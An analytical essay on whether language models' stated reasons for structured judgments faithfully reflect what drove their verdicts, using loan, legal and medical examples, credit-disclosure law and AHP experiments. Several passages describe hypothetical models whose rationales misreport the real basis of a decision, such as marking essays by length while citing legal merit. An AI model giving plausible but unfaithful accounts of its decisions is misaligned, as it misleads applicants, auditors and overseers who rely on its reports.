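# Can language models explain structured judgments as human experts do?

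## Structured decisions and the reasons models give for them

In a structured decision, someone judges cases or options on a set of named criteria. A criterion is a single feature, such as an applicant's income or a drug's safety; some papers call it a cue or an attribute. Lenders, doctors, courts and examiners have long made such decisions. People now also give them to large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM can generate reasons along with its verdict. Some researchers claim that LLMs' judgments are structured, explainable and close to those of human experts.

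A lender might compare credit applicants on repayment history, income and existing debt. A doctor choosing between two drugs might consider how well each one works, how safe it is, how reliably patients keep taking it and how long the benefit lasts. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave language models roughly these criteria in a set of invented drug choices. Legal questions often have the same form. To decide how distinctive a trademark is, a lawyer can ask what kind of product it names, how closely the word relates to that product and how original it is. ("Salt" has an obvious link to table salt and hardly any to shoes.) Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, arrived at those three criteria by pooling lists from groups of law students.

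Criteria usually pull in different directions, so the judge also has to settle how much each one counts. That amount is the criterion's weight. Han and colleagues write the decision as a weighted sum. Each option *a* gets a score *s* on every criterion *c*, and the judge multiplies each score by the weight *w* of its criterion and adds up the products:

total(*a*) = *w*₁ · *s*(*a*, *c*₁) + *w*₂ · *s*(*a*, *c*₂) + … + *w*ₘ · *s*(*a*, *c*ₘ)

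The option with the highest total wins. A checklist is a weighted sum in which every item has the same weight. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist to score chatbot answers to patients. The judge marks each required piece of advice as present or absent, and the score is the share present. Some structured decisions are not weighted sums. For example, an examiner who fails every answer that omits a decisive statute, however good the rest is, applies a cut-off.

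A rationale is the set of reasons a person or model states for a judgment. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reprints several rationales for one essay from the Thai bar exam. One examiner gave the essay 1.0, commenting that the conclusion pointed in the right direction but the reasoning omitted Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. Another gave it 7.0, commenting that the conclusion was correct and the section was implied, though not named. The LLM GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and its rationale also mentions the missing citation. All three rationales identify the same gap, but the marks differ because each grader deducted a different amount for it. A rationale can therefore identify a criterion correctly while giving almost no indication of how much weight it received.

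### Verdict and rationale as generated text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It reads a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle. To get a structured decision, a user writes a prompt that sets out the cases, the criteria and the form of the reply. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a system with two outputs, a ranking of the candidates and a free-text explanation of the ranking. The same cycle produces both, so the "A" in "applicant A" is generated in the same way as the words "because of her repayment history".

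In a traditional credit scorecard, a program adds up points by a fixed formula, so anyone who has the formula can check which points decided the case. An LLM's reply may also contain weights, scores and a total, but the model generated those figures as text, and its verdict may not match the arithmetic.

A model's written reasons can have all the parts of professional work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a procedure for drafting decisions in Polish procurement appeals. The draft outcome is "upheld", "dismissed" or "partially upheld". The justification typically identifies the legal basis, matches the facts to the statute's conditions, discusses both sides' positions and ends in a reasoned conclusion.

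The prompt normally determines whether a model gives its rationale or its verdict first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses one prompt that asks for a detailed explanation before the verdict and another that asks for the verdict alone. Order matters because an ordinary LLM generates each token from the text already there, as Devasier (2026) points out in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*. A rationale can therefore shape the verdict only if it comes first. Devasier studies diffusion language models, which are an exception. They refine all positions of the reply together, so the order on the page is little evidence of which part was settled first.

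A rationale that a model gives before its verdict may not be the real reason for that verdict. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language software, describes systems in which the predicting component receives only the explanation and never the original case. An LLM under an ordinary prompt instead generates the verdict from a text that contains both the applicants' data and the rationale, so the verdict may depend on the data in ways that the rationale omits. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues note that a model's answer need not follow causally from its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards that answer.

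Placing a rationale last limits what it could have influenced, but the rationale may still be true. A person who decides in a moment and explains afterwards may well explain the decision correctly.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Claims about LLM judgment often combine three things: that the model reaches the same verdict as experts, that it gives similar reasons, and that its verdict was based on those reasons. In one paper, for example, Han and colleagues refer to closer alignment with expert judgments, models that better reflect expert decision logic, and more trustworthy explanations. A reader could easily take these to be a single achievement.

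Testing whether models agree with experts' verdicts requires only a list of the experts' answers. Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, claim human-expert-level solutions to problems with many criteria, and they measure how often the models' answers match reference answers. This is a reasonable test of the answers, but it does not show how the models or the experts reached them.

Two judges can give the same answer for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues describe a case in which a clinician and a model both rated a chatbot's reply to a patient as incomplete. The clinician objected that the reply lacked a warning to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model's rationale listed other omissions: advice on when to seek further help, and conditions such as preeclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy) that would make the activity unsafe. Comparing only the verdicts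 would count this as a success, but someone who rewrote the reply to meet the model's objections could still leave out the warning that the clinician wanted.

A model's reasons can differ from an expert's without being worse, though. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) study models that check false claims about scientific papers, and they treat reaching the expert's verdict and following the expert's reasoning as separate targets. Where a model's reasoning differs from the expert's, they ask whether it is supported by the cited study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to justify the verdict. Reasoning that meets all three criteria is a valid alternative. Low agreement with experts' reasoning may therefore mean that the model argued badly, or only that the case allowed more than one good argument.

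Comparing a model with experts cannot determine whether its stated reasons are the ones its verdict rested on. Suppose a model marks law essays, and its comments praise or fault the legal reasoning in the terms an examiner would use, but its marks actually follow the length of the essay. If the longer essays in a batch happen to be the better ones, both the marks and the comments will agree with the examiner's. The comments still misreport the basis of the marks, and the first long, bad essay will get a high mark. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can also give a wrong answer with an accurate account of what produced it, which is useful to someone trying to repair the model.

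### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms for this distinction, plausibility and faithfulness, come from research on explaining language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged other researchers to stop confusing the two. Drawing on earlier work, they defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A plausible rationale, then, is one that a competent reader finds convincing, and a faithful rationale is one that correctly reports what the judgment rested on. These definitions apply to people as well, so one can also ask whether the Thai examiners' comments report what the marks rested on.

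Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that neither faithfulness nor plausibility implies the other. A copy of all the numbers inside a model is a perfectly faithful explanation, since those numbers produced the output, but no reader could understand it. If researchers instead ask readers which features they would have relied on and present their answer as the model's explanation, the readers will find it entirely convincing, even though it has nothing to do with the model.

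The second case is more realistic than it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, explains each decision after the fact. Such training rewards text that resembles what a person would have written, but doesn't ensure that the text accurately describes how the decision was made. They regard a plausible but unfaithful rationale as potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation and takes it for the program's reasoning. A lender is in a similar position, and the law may require it to give applicants reasons. If the model relied on race or gender, a plausible explanation about income and debt would hide this from both the lender and the applicant.

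Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of rationales measure only plausibility, not whether a rationale describes how the model reached its decision, because a rater who already knew that would not need the explanation. Plausibility ratings also depend on the rater. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical rationale full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. When a rationale is unconvincing, a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the fault lies in the decision or in the explanation. Lyu and colleagues note that if a rationale cites a feature no expert would consider, either the model relied on that feature or the rationale misdescribes a sensible decision.

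Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and they ask instead when an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. An explanation such as "Repayment history mattered most" can be accurate even though it gives no figures and does not mention the other criteria.

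### The loan example

In an invented example, a lender uses a model to compare two loan applicants, A and B, on repayment history, income and low debt. Each applicant has a rating of −1, 0 or 1 on each criterion, where 1 is the best for the lender (so a 1 on low debt means little debt). A's ratings are 1, 1 and 0, and B's are −1, 0 and 1. Subtracting B's ratings from A's gives 2, 1 and −1, so A is far ahead on repayment history, somewhat ahead on income and somewhat behind on debt. The model chooses A and names repayment history as the most important criterion. Freedman and Toni use the same coding with four criteria, and also have the model choose an option and name the single most important criterion.

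Assume for now that the model's choice follows a weighted sum. Call the weights *r* for repayment history, *i* for income and *d* for low debt. Each criterion contributes its weight times the difference between the applicants, so A's lead over B is 2*r* + *i* − *d*, and the choice is A whenever that figure is above zero. The driver is the criterion that contributed most to the particular choice. Here are five sets of weights that the model might have:

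| Weights (*r*, *i*, *d*) | Contributions | A's lead | Choice | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 1.2 | A | repayment history |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 | 0.9 | A | repayment history |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.6 | 0.1 | A | repayment history |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.8 | A | income |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.1, −0.7 | −0.2 | B | low debt |

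The choice of A rules out only the last row. If "mattered most" means that repayment history did the most to put A ahead, the model's statement is true in the first three rows, but those rows describe quite different lenders. In the second row, income has more weight than repayment history, which contributes most to A's lead only because the applicants differ so much on it. In the third, debt has twice the weight of repayment history, and A would have lost with slightly more debt. If "mattered most" means "has the largest weight", the statement is true only in the first row. In the fourth row it is false under either meaning, but the model could still give exactly the same reply.

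Choosing A implies that 2*r* + *i* is greater than *d*. The statement about the driver is true when 2*r* is greater than *i*, which the choice does not establish. If all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1 are equally likely, five in six lead to A, and income is the driver in about 31% of those.

The uncertainty is even greater than this, because the weighted sum was an assumption. The model might have applied a cut-off, rejecting anyone with a repayment rating of −1. Or it might have favoured A because A came first in the prompt, even though order was not one of the criteria.

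A second decision would help a little. Suppose the next pair differs by 1 on repayment history, by −1 on income and not at all on debt. The first and third sets of weights favour the first applicant, while the second and fourth favour the second. If the model picks the second applicant, we still can't tell whether the statement about A and B was true, because it is true under one of the two remaining sets and false under the other. Researchers need many varied decisions to narrow the weights down, and the estimates they get from those decisions are called the fitted weights.

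## What an explanation of a judgment has to do

Suppose the lender in the loan example has money for one loan, the model picks A, and B asks why. The lender could give a justification, such as that A repays on time and people who repay on time are good risks. A justification offers reasons that support the verdict, whether or not they helped produce it. The lender could instead give a causal account, which describes what produced the verdict.

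The same sentence can both justify a choice and explain what caused it. If the model chose A because of repayment history, "A has the better repayment history" does both. If the model chose A because of income, the sentence still justifies the choice, since A's record is better and lenders have good reason to care about that, but it doesn't explain why the model chose A. If the model chose A because A came first in the prompt, "A came first" accurately explains the choice but doesn't justify it.

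A reader can check a justification using the two applications and some knowledge of lending, but checking a causal account requires evidence about the judge, such as how it decides other cases. A faithful rationale is a correct causal account, while a plausible one may not even be a good justification. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute models' explanations of their own decisions to a capacity for rationalisation, by which they mean generating justifications. If they are right, a lender who asks the model why it chose A will get a justification and must check separately whether it is also a causal account.

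### Who needs which

B may want to correct a mistake in her file, object that the lender should not have used some piece of information, or improve her chances next time. For any of these, she needs to know what the model's choice depended on. A justification unrelated to the choice could lead her to correct a figure that made no difference.

A justification is often enough for a senior loan officer who has to approve or overturn the choice. She has both applications and knows lending, so if the model writes that A repays on time, she can look that up and decide how much it matters. But a justification is not enough if she wants to know whether she can skip the check on the next hundred cases, because that depends on what the model responds to.

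An auditor examines the system over thousands of decisions, perhaps to find out whether it uses race or a proxy for race. Few applicants are perfect on every criterion, so even a discriminatory lender could find a respectable justification for almost any refusal. The auditor therefore needs to know what caused the decisions, and needs evidence of this that is independent of the rationales.

The explanation a court needs depends on the question before it. Judges reviewing a ruling on appeal mostly ask whether its reasons justify the result. In a discrimination claim against a lender, judges have to establish why the lender refused the loan, and then whether the law allows a refusal for that reason.

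### Why A rather than B

B was in effect asking "why A rather than me?", which calls for a contrastive explanation. Such an explanation gives what made the difference between the actual outcome and a particular alternative, and leaves out what the two have in common. The sum in the loan example does this, because A's lead of 2*r* + *i* − *d* comes entirely from differences between the applicants. If A and B had equally low debt, debt would add nothing to the lead and would not belong in the answer, even if it had the largest weight.

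The right answer can depend on the alternative. Take a third applicant, C, rated 1 on repayment history, −1 on income and 0 on low debt. A is rated 1, 1 and 0, so A and C differ only on income. "Repayment history" is therefore the wrong answer to "why A rather than C?", even if it is the right answer to "why A rather than B?"

Most credit applicants are judged against a pass mark rather than against another applicant, so someone has to choose what to compare them with when explaining a refusal. In the United States, Regulation B, a federal rule, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to choose those reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people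 who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

An applicant's main weakness can depend on whether she is compared with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose B gets 10 points for repayment history and 20 for income. People who only just passed average 20 and 25, so B is 10 points short on repayment history and 5 on income, and her main weakness is repayment history. Applicants as a whole average 22 and 40, which leaves her 12 points short on repayment history and 20 on income, so her main weakness is income. The lender could truthfully put either at the top of the letter, as long as it said which comparison it used.

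### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the verdict, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan." The table below shows how changing B's ratings would affect A's lead under three sets of weights. B's ratings are −1, 0 and 1, and each of the last two columns raises one of her ratings to the maximum of 1 and keeps the others the same. B gets the loan when A's lead drops below zero.

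| Weights (*r*, *i*, *d*) | Driver | A's lead now | A's lead if B's repayment rating were 1 | A's lead if B's income rating were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | repayment history | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | repayment history | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | income | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Under all three sets of weights, the model picks A, and it could tell B that repayment history mattered most. With the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, that is true, but B would have needed a higher income as well as a spotless record to get the loan. With 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, a better record would have been enough. With 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the statement is false, and only the rise in income would have been enough by itself. So even when the statement is true, B can't work out from it what she would have had to change.

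One decision usually has many true counterfactual explanations, and which one helps depends on what the person wants to do. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" would help someone planning to sue but not someone planning to reapply. A counterfactual explanation is a claim about how the model would behave, so it can also be false. The lender can test it by running the altered application through the model, which is safer than asking the model to predict the outcome.

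### What lenders and other deciders must disclose

Regulation B requires the reasons for a refusal to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant missed a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's comments as of late August 2026, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If a scoring system marked B down for the age of her car, the lender has to tell her so, even if she can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender must therefore give a causal account, even when that account looks like a poor justification.

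People have to meet much the same standard. When a loan officer decides by judgment, the reasons must relate to what that officer actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If an applicant passes a scoring system but then fails an officer's assessment, the reasons must come from the assessment. If a factor such as a past bankruptcy led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor. Under an appendix to Regulation B, a lender that ticks reasons on a printed form can't just tick the nearest one if it used a different reason. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

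A plausible but unfaithful rationale therefore doesn't satisfy Regulation B. The CFPB's comments on these notices don't mention language models, but "considered or scored" is a broad phrase, and a lender who pastes a model's rationale into a refusal letter is stating that those factors decided the case. Even a faithful notice can leave out a lot, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, for example. The comments also don't require the lender to say what would have changed the result.

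The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford even €10 a month.

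The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help people contest automated decisions, which the GDPR also lets them do, and that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons behind those decisions. If the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how the real assessment produced its result, and an account of the equal weighting alone would not be enough.

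The Court also ruled that a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not a sufficient explanation, even if it is accurate, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a case like CK's, the Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the GDPR by telling her how far different data would have led to a different result.

So an unfaithful rationale also fails under the GDPR, even if it is plausible, but the person who receives it may struggle to show that it is unfaithful. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should get the formula, the values the agency had assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not include such a list in its answer. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or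 other people's data, it must give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024) provides a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The article can therefore apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help, which the GDPR right may not cover. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

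Article 86 has no wording equivalent to "actually considered" or "actually applied". A false statement about the system's role could hardly count as an explanation of that role. But "main elements of the decision" might mean the grounds on which the organisation defends its decision, and a plausible but unfaithful rationale could then satisfy the article. A court that reasoned from the purpose of the right, as the Court of Justice did in CK's case, would probably reject such a rationale. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

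Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026, postpones many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. According to the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus changes neither the article nor the date it began to apply.

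The article probably does little for someone like B yet. The AI Act Service Desk's *AI Act Explorer* shows that the section classifying systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that putting one unit on the market before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type. Read literally, the exemption covers nearly every model that private lenders use today. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

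### Judging an explanation by whether people can act on it

CK needed an explanation she could use, and Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers judge models' explanations of their own decisions partly by this standard. They call it actionability, meaning how far an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They consider these explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. Their opinion paper reports no experiments.

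Part of their case is that faithfulness is hard to test. Researchers usually test it by altering the input and checking whether the output changes. But an LLM can answer differently when someone runs the same prompt twice or deletes a comma, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the stated reason. They also point out that a faithful explanation may be too technical for the people who need it.

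They then describe ways an explanation can be valuable without reporting how the model reached its answer. A model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could argue different positions for a group that has to deliberate. An LLM could also put an explanation from a more reliable method into plain language. They warn that in this last use the LLM may leave things out or invent causes, and they recommend a step to verify its wording.

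An unfaithful reason can lead an applicant to change the wrong thing. Suppose that under the earlier weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, where income was the driver, the model tells B that repayment history decided the matter. She pays every bill on time for two years, applies again against the same rival and loses by 0.3. A higher income would have won her the loan. The explanation was clear and gave her something definite to do, but it was about the wrong criterion.

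Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. Yet when they discuss support for human decisions, they argue against treating explanations as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning, and in their conclusion they urge researchers to stop making faithfulness a primary objective. These positions are hard to reconcile as general claims about explanations.

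They are easier to reconcile once we ask what each person is acting on. The doctor is acting on the patient, and whether a fever points to an infection doesn't depend on whether the fever influenced the model's output, so the doctor can check the argument and use it if it is sound. B is trying to change the output of the lender's model, and her plan works only if the model responds to repayment history as its explanation said. A developer who relies on a model's stated reasons to repair it has the same problem, and an unfaithful explanation would help either of them only by luck.

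Even the doctor takes a risk, because people can find a model's explanation persuasive when its answer is wrong, as happened in studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite. One safeguard they suggest is to have the model produce arguments but no final decision. I think their proposal works best in this setting, because there is no verdict that the arguments could misreport.

How researchers measure usefulness also matters. The paper proposes that non-experts rate the quality and usefulness of explanations for their own tasks. B would probably have rated the advice about repayment history highly on the day she received it. For decision support, the paper proposes experiments that measure how explanations affect people's accuracy and how often they wrongly override the system. A comparable test for loan applicants would check whether the model approves them after they follow the explanation.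 B's bad advice would fail that test, but so would some faithful explanations. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, repayment history really was the main reason for the rejection, but improving it would still not have been enough for approval.

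## Procedures that make a model state its criteria and weights

A lender can have a model state its criteria and how much each one counts, then calculate the choice from those figures, instead of asking the model to explain a choice it has already made. Decision analysts designed such procedures for managers and committees long before LLMs existed, and researchers now use them with models. The procedures produce stated weights, meaning the importance that the judge says each criterion has.

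### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) in the 1970s. It starts with a list of criteria, which for the loan are repayment history, income and low debt. The judge compares the criteria two at a time and gives each pair a number from 1 to 9. A 1 means the two are equally important, a 3 means the first is slightly more important, a 5 clearly more, a 7 very strongly more and a 9 extremely more. The even numbers are for judgments in between. If the first criterion is less important, the judge uses a fraction such as 1/3.

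AHP treats each number as a ratio of weights, so a 3, which is labelled "slightly more important", gives the first criterion three times the weight of the second. A judge who chooses by the label may not intend so large a difference.

Suppose the model rates repayment history 2 over income and 3 over low debt, and rates income 2 over low debt. Each entry in the table below compares the criterion in its row with the one in its column.

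| | Repayment history | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Income | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Low debt | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Column total | 1.83 | 3.5 | 6 |

To get the weights, divide every entry by the total of its column and then average each row:

| | Repayment history | Income | Low debt | Weight (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
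| Income | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.30 |
| Low debt | 0.182 | 0.143 | 0.167 | 0.16 |

Saaty's own method instead uses the principal eigenvector of the table *A*. This is a list of weights *w* that multiplying by *A* only rescales, so that *A* · *w* = λ · *w* for some number λ. Here it gives the same weights to two decimal places.

The model's three comparisons don't quite fit together. If repayment history counts twice as much as income, and income twice as much as low debt, then repayment history should count four times as much as low debt, but the model said three. The consistency ratio measures how large such mismatches are. For each criterion, multiply the entries in its row by the weights of the columns, add up the products and divide by the criterion's own weight. For repayment history this gives

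(1 × 0.539 + 2 × 0.297 + 3 × 0.164) / 0.539 ≈ 3.01

With three criteria, perfectly consistent comparisons would give exactly 3 every time. The average over the three rows, which estimates λ, is about 3.009. For *n* criteria, the rest of the calculation is:

consistency index = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) = 0.009 / 2 ≈ 0.005

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index = 0.005 / 0.58 ≈ 0.01

The random index is the average consistency index of tables filled in at random, and for three criteria it is 0.58. By convention, the ratio of the consistency index to the random index should not exceed 0.1, so the model's comparisons pass easily. A judge whose comparisons fail is supposed to reconsider them.

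The last step is the weighted sum. In full AHP, the judge first compares the options in pairs under each criterion. If A's repayment history rated 5 over B's, A would score 5/6 on that criterion and B 1/6. The loan example already has ratings, so they can go straight into the sum. A gets 0.54 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.84 and B gets −0.54 + 0 + 0.16 = −0.38. A wins by 1.22, of which repayment history contributes 1.08. The lender now has a numerical rationale, and anyone can check that the figures lead to A.

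### Law students and small models

Han and colleagues built a benchmark, LEGAL-AHP, to test whether LLMs can carry out the whole procedure. They took questions from LegalBench, an existing test of legal reasoning with official answers, and had ten pairs of law master's students work through them with AHP. Each pair took two of five kinds of question, such as what type of trademark a name is, or whether a New York judge may ethically do a certain thing. A specialist in multi-criteria decisions guided the students through 450 training questions. The students then worked through another 75 by themselves, choosing three to seven criteria, comparing them and calculating the weights.

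Han and colleagues threw out 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons too inconsistent. They kept no sets on privacy policies, which left 60 questions. On the task of labelling the parts of court decisions, they kept only one pair's work, and its answers matched LegalBench's 60% of the time. On the other three kinds of question, the students' majority answers matched LegalBench's 87% or 93% of the time. The paper's "expert judgments" therefore come from trained students, and only from the eight sets that were kept.

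The paper's example table suggests one reason so many sets failed. A pair of students rated the subject of a paragraph 5 over its level of precision, and precision 5 over consistency of wording. Those ratings imply 25 for subject over wording, but the students gave it 7, which makes the consistency ratio about 0.16, over the limit. Even a 9, the top of the scale, would have left the ratio at about 0.1. Someone who strongly prefers one criterion to a second, and the second to a third, therefore cannot express those preferences consistently on this scale.

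Han and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. They compared four ways of running AHP with a baseline, an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples. The first described the whole procedure in one prompt. The second took the model through it in three turns (criteria, then weights and scores, then the decision). The third and fourth divided the work among several copies of the model. The researchers defined the copies' roles in the third, and a coordinating model defined them in the fourth. The table gives the percentage of the 60 questions on which each version matched LegalBench's answer.

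| Version | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AHP | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| AHP in one prompt | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AHP in three turns | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| AHP, roles set by researchers | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| AHP, roles set by a model | not tested | not tested | 65.0 | 81.7 |

AHP beat the ordinary prompt in only two of the 14 comparisons, both with GPT-4o-mini. The larger gain was about five more correct answers out of 60, which could be luck. In several other comparisons, AHP lowered accuracy substantially. Mistral's accuracy fell by almost half when the model had to play four roles in turn.

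Han and colleagues' claim of closer alignment with expert judgments is harder to check. They compared the models' decisions with the students' but give no figures for the ordinary prompt in that comparison, so readers can't tell whether the other prompts improved agreement. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the students 80% of the time with AHP in one prompt, 69.3% with roles set by a model and 61% with AHP in three turns.

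Han and colleagues had another LLM read the criteria that each version of the procedure produced and pick the version whose criteria were closest to the students'. With GPT-4o-mini, it picked the three-turn version for 40 of 75 questions and the one-prompt version for only 13. Yet the three-turn version agreed least with the students' decisions, and the one-prompt version agreed most. The LLM's picks may be unreliable, but if they are roughly right, a model that lists the students' criteria won't necessarily decide as the students did.

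A test outside law gave equally mixed results. Han and colleagues asked two of the models to rank ten leading universities, and compared the results with the published QS and U.S. News rankings. AHP brought GPT-4o-mini closer to the QS ranking and further from the U.S. News one, and did the opposite for Qwen2.5. On the QS ranking, each change amounts to one more or one fewer pair of universities in the right order, out of 45 pairs.

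The paper also contains an error in its formula for the weights, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method. The formula divides each entry by the total of its row instead of its column, then averages the columns instead of the rows. With the loan comparisons, that would produce weights of 0.16 for repayment history, 0.30 for income and 0.54 for low debt, which reverses the model's order of importance. The error probably didn't affect the results, because the students were instructed to average the rows and the models were left to work out the weights without a formula.

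### A claim of human-expert level

Wang and colleagues report much higher figures. They had models grade suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet were right roughly 60% of the time at best. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step raised this to around 70%. The researchers then trained three small open models further on examples of the task, using LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that trains only a small set of added parameters. With 500 examples, accuracy rose to about 95% overall and close to 99% on suppliers. They base their claim of human-expert performance on this result.

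The figure's meaning depends on who supplied the right answers. The air quality grades came with a public dataset from the website Kaggle. The paper describes them as expert evaluations but doesn't identify the experts. It describes the customer satisfaction data as synthetic, so no expert can have assessed those customers. For suppliers, Wang and colleagues calculated weights with AHP and a related method for handling vague grades, and the supplier grades apparently come from that calculation. They had no human expert grade the same cases, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

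The supplier weights are also odd. The researchers gave profit margin 56.5% of the weight, delivery 26.2%, shipping mode 11.8% and market 5.5%, and then divided each share among the possible values. Late delivery got 7.46% and on-time delivery only 4.45%. If these figures work as points, a supplier scores higher for delivering late than for delivering on time. A supply-chain expert would presumably object, but a model that had learned to reproduce the grades would be marked correct for agreeing with them.

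Fine-tuning on 500 graded cases is a good way to teach a model a fixed grading rule. A success rate of 95% shows that the models learned the rule, or something that nearly always gives the same result. It would show expert-level judgment only if the rule itself captured expert judgment. Fine-tuning also doesn't make a model explain its grades. The basic prompts ask only for a grade, so in those runs the model gives no rationale to test.

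### Rules instead of weights

Some decisions don't suit fixed weights. DEX (Decision EXpert) replaces them with tables of rules. Each criterion takes a few values in words, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and a table gives the result for every combination. Bohanec, who helped to develop DEX, and two colleagues tried it with chatbots on the purchase of an electric car. *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič, 2025) includes a table by ChatGPT that combines the car's price with its registration fee. For the cheapest cars, a high fee raises the purchase cost from "very low" to "medium". For the most expensive cars, the cost is "high" whatever the fee, so no single weight for the fee could describe both cases.

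The chatbots were good at the early stages. Within a minute, each produced a long, well-organised list of criteria, which Bohanec and colleagues consider the most valuable thing LLMs offer decision analysts. ChatGPT then arranged its criteria in a tree that needed 20 rule tables.

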